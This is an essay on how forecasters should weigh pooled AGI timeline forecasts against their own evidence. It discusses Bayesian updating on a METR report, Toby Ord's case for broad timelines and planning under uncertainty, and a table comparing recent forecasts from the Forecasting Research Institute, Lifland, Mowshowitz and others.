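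Sometimes a forecaster should hold a more extreme probability than anyone she consults. In *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), Kenny Easwaran and colleagues discuss cases in which people with different evidence strengthen each other's conclusions. Suppose two forecasters each started with a 50% chance of AGI by 2035, and separate evidence raised both to 70%. Someone with all the evidence should multiply the two increases in the odds, which gives 84%, while averaging the two probabilities gives only 70%. If the same report had raised both forecasts, 70% would be right.

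Another argument for moving toward the group applies even if the forecasters aren't peers. The averaged curve's CRPS is never worse than the members' average CRPS, so a forecaster with no reason to think she is better than a typical member should expect to do at least as well by adopting that curve. The argument is weaker if she has such a reason.

### Good reasons to stay away from the pooled date

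A forecaster may have evidence that the group lacks. Anthropic's staff, for example, have seen the data in METR's report that outsiders could not check. They should give less weight to an outside panel than others should, though they should also consider that people who expect rapid progress are more likely to join an AI company. Outsiders can give insiders' opinions some weight without adopting them, as the AI Futures Project did in April 2026 when it counted AI company researchers' early dates as a small reason to expect AGI sooner.

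A pooled date can miss public evidence that appeared after the forecasts were collected. The Forecasting Research Institute finished its latest AGI survey on May 11, 2026, almost six months before METR's report. Together, the experts' median answers imply a 20% chance of recognised AGI by 2039, a quarter of the 80% they gave to recognition before 2100.

Suppose a forecaster fully adopts that 20% and then reads the report. If she thinks such a report is five times as likely in a world where AGI arrives by 2039 as in one where it doesn't, her odds rise from 1:4 to 5:4, a probability of 56%. If she thinks it is only twice as likely, her probability rises to 33%. In both cases she has deferred to the panel on everything it knew, yet her forecast differs from its published figure. The panelists might well change their forecasts too if someone asked them again.

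The panel may also be the wrong one to follow. Todd compared forecasts with eighteen months of AI progress and found that superforecasters and the general public had underestimated it most. AI experts underestimated it less, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. It would have worked well to take whatever the leaders predicted for six months' time and expect it in six to eighteen months. These results are a good reason not to give superforecasters extra weight on AI merely because of their record in geopolitics. They are a weaker reason to follow company leaders on dates decades away, since anyone who tends to predict early dates will look skilful during a period of fast progress.

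Correcting for an unrepresentative group is difficult even when the bias is real. In 2021 Lifland's median was 2060, and he assumed that people who already expect AI soon are more likely to work on AI safety. That selection effect is plausible, but it doesn't determine how many years to add to the group's date. His median fell to 2050 the next year, after AI did much better on mathematics and general knowledge tests than he and other forecasters had expected.

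Finally, the pooled date may describe a different event from the one a forecaster cares about. Hadshar gives an example from the tournament, where superforecasters expected a system to pass the four tests by 2060. In a survey afterwards, they gave AGI only a 13% chance of arriving by 2070, with AGI defined as cheap AI that could fully substitute for human labour or transform the economy just as much. A forecaster who cares about AGI in this sense should not move their date towards 2060.

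Even that survey's answers about AGI were not very consistent. About 26% of the superforecasters gave AGI at least a 50% chance by 2070, yet about 38% agreed that it would arise within fifty years, a deadline only two years later. Someone who wants to defer to this group first has to choose which answer to use.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

Ord's essay for Forethought treats lasting disagreement as a reason to be less certain, rather than as a contest between "short" and "long" timelines, for two reasons. First, a forecaster who gives a narrow range must think it very unlikely that any well-informed person who disagrees sees the matter more clearly, but between peers the other person does so half the time. Second, many of the experts have broad distributions. Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil had very different medians in 2023 for when AI could replace 99% of remote workers, but their distributions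 overlapped a great deal. Ord thinks mixing the three distributions would be a reasonable approach.

Ord's own forecast is for transformative AI, with a median of 2038 and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years. Ord loosely defines transformative AI as AI that could take over the world if its goals were wrong and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

The peer argument supports a range this broad only if a forecaster gives substantial weight to people at both ends. Someone with good evidence against one group's reasoning could justify a narrower range. A broad range also doesn't determine where the centre is, since two distributions can both cover a century while one gives a 20% chance to the next five years and the other gives 60%. Even a broad distribution has to change when important evidence arrives, such as METR's report, which came out after Ord wrote.

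Ord argues against planning for a single year, even the most likely one. He compares an official who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't. Planning only for an early date is also a mistake. If transformative AI arrives in 2028, much of the world will look as it does now, but if it arrives in 2035, there may be different leading companies, a different US government and much stronger public feeling about AI, so a plan based on today's circumstances could be useless.

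Ord's example of a long project is a book that needs about five years to have much effect. Ord gives transformative AI about a 20% chance of arriving in that time, so the book keeps roughly 80% of its expected value. In early 2026, Kokotajlo's median for a similar event was four years away, which would leave the book with less than half. Two people who both accept broad timelines can therefore disagree about whether to start writing.

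Mowshowitz expects AI to advance much faster than Ord did, but reaches a similar conclusion about plans. In Mowshowitz's view, a good plan depends neither on superintelligence arriving after 2027 nor on something decisive happening in 2027.

Commenters mostly accepted the broad distribution but disagreed about what follows from it. The commenter who avoids deference cascades thought most people should still concentrate on early dates. They argued that a year of work can achieve more if AI comes soon, because the danger is greater and the near future is easier to plan for, and that the work would usually still be useful if AI came later. Another commenter doubted that it would, because AI companies have used the possibility of early AGI to justify racing towards it. A third disputed Ord's belief that people working on AI safety already prepare enough for early dates, and thought they should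 put more effort into slowing AI development.

Readers also objected to the event Ord was forecasting. Ord had offered three examples of transformative effects: AI that could take over the world, AI that had made half of all people permanently unemployable, and AI that had doubled the pace of technological progress. Several readers replied that these could happen years apart and that people might never agree on whether the first had happened. Ord answered that a precise event can be less useful. For example, a forecast about replacing 99% of remote jobs depends heavily on the last few jobs, perhaps ones that the law reserves for humans, and is little help in judging when people need to have made AI safe. This is a fair defence for someone making plans, but the imprecise event makes Ord's 2038 difficult to pool with anyone else's date.

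One reader asked how to explain a broad distribution to friends briefly. Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out AI of this kind before 2030 and think it will probably arrive before 2040. Someone else suggested giving the dates by which the probability reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, but the reader thought three numbers would confuse most people even more.

### Current dates side by side

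The newest personal forecasts give much earlier dates than the latest figure from the Forecasting Research Institute's panel, but few of them refer to the same event or use the same statistic.

| Forecaster | Event | Statistic | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting Research Institute experts, spring 2026 | Most panelists agree that AGI exists | Median date, if it happens before 2100 | 2050 |
| The institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | Same | Same | 2047 |
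| Ord, 2026 | Transformative AI | Own median | 2038 |
| Commenter on Ord's essay, 2026 | Full automation of AI research | Own median, with little deference | About 2031 |
| Mowshowitz, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Own chance of arrival in 2027 | Somewhat below 50% |
| Lifland, November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher, without a deliberate slowdown | Own median | 2027 |
| Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | AI that can do all white-collar work, without a deliberate slowdown | Range of individual chances before 2028 | 35–65% |

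The 23 years between Lifland's date and the experts' don't measure how much they disagree, because the two dates are for different events. Lifland's is for an AI researcher that doesn't have to be able to do any other job, while the panel's is for an AGI that must cover every mainly non-physical occupation and convince most of the panelists. Lifland also assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, and had six more months of evidence than the panel.

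The last row allows a closer comparison. AI that can do all white-collar work is at least as capable as the panel's AGI, although it might take a few years to reach the market and be recognized as AGI by the panelists. Lifland and colleagues each give such AI at least a 35% chance before 2028. The panel's answers imply only a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, more than a decade later. That delay could hardly explain the whole gap, so the two groups either disagree substantially or did until METR's report came out.

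Someone who gave both groups equal weight and ignored the differences between their questions would get a distribution much like the one Ord recommends. If the panel's answers imply almost no chance before 2028 and the AI Futures forecasters average about 50%, the combined chance is about 25%. At least 40% would fall after 2039 or on "never", because the panel puts 80% there and has half the weight.
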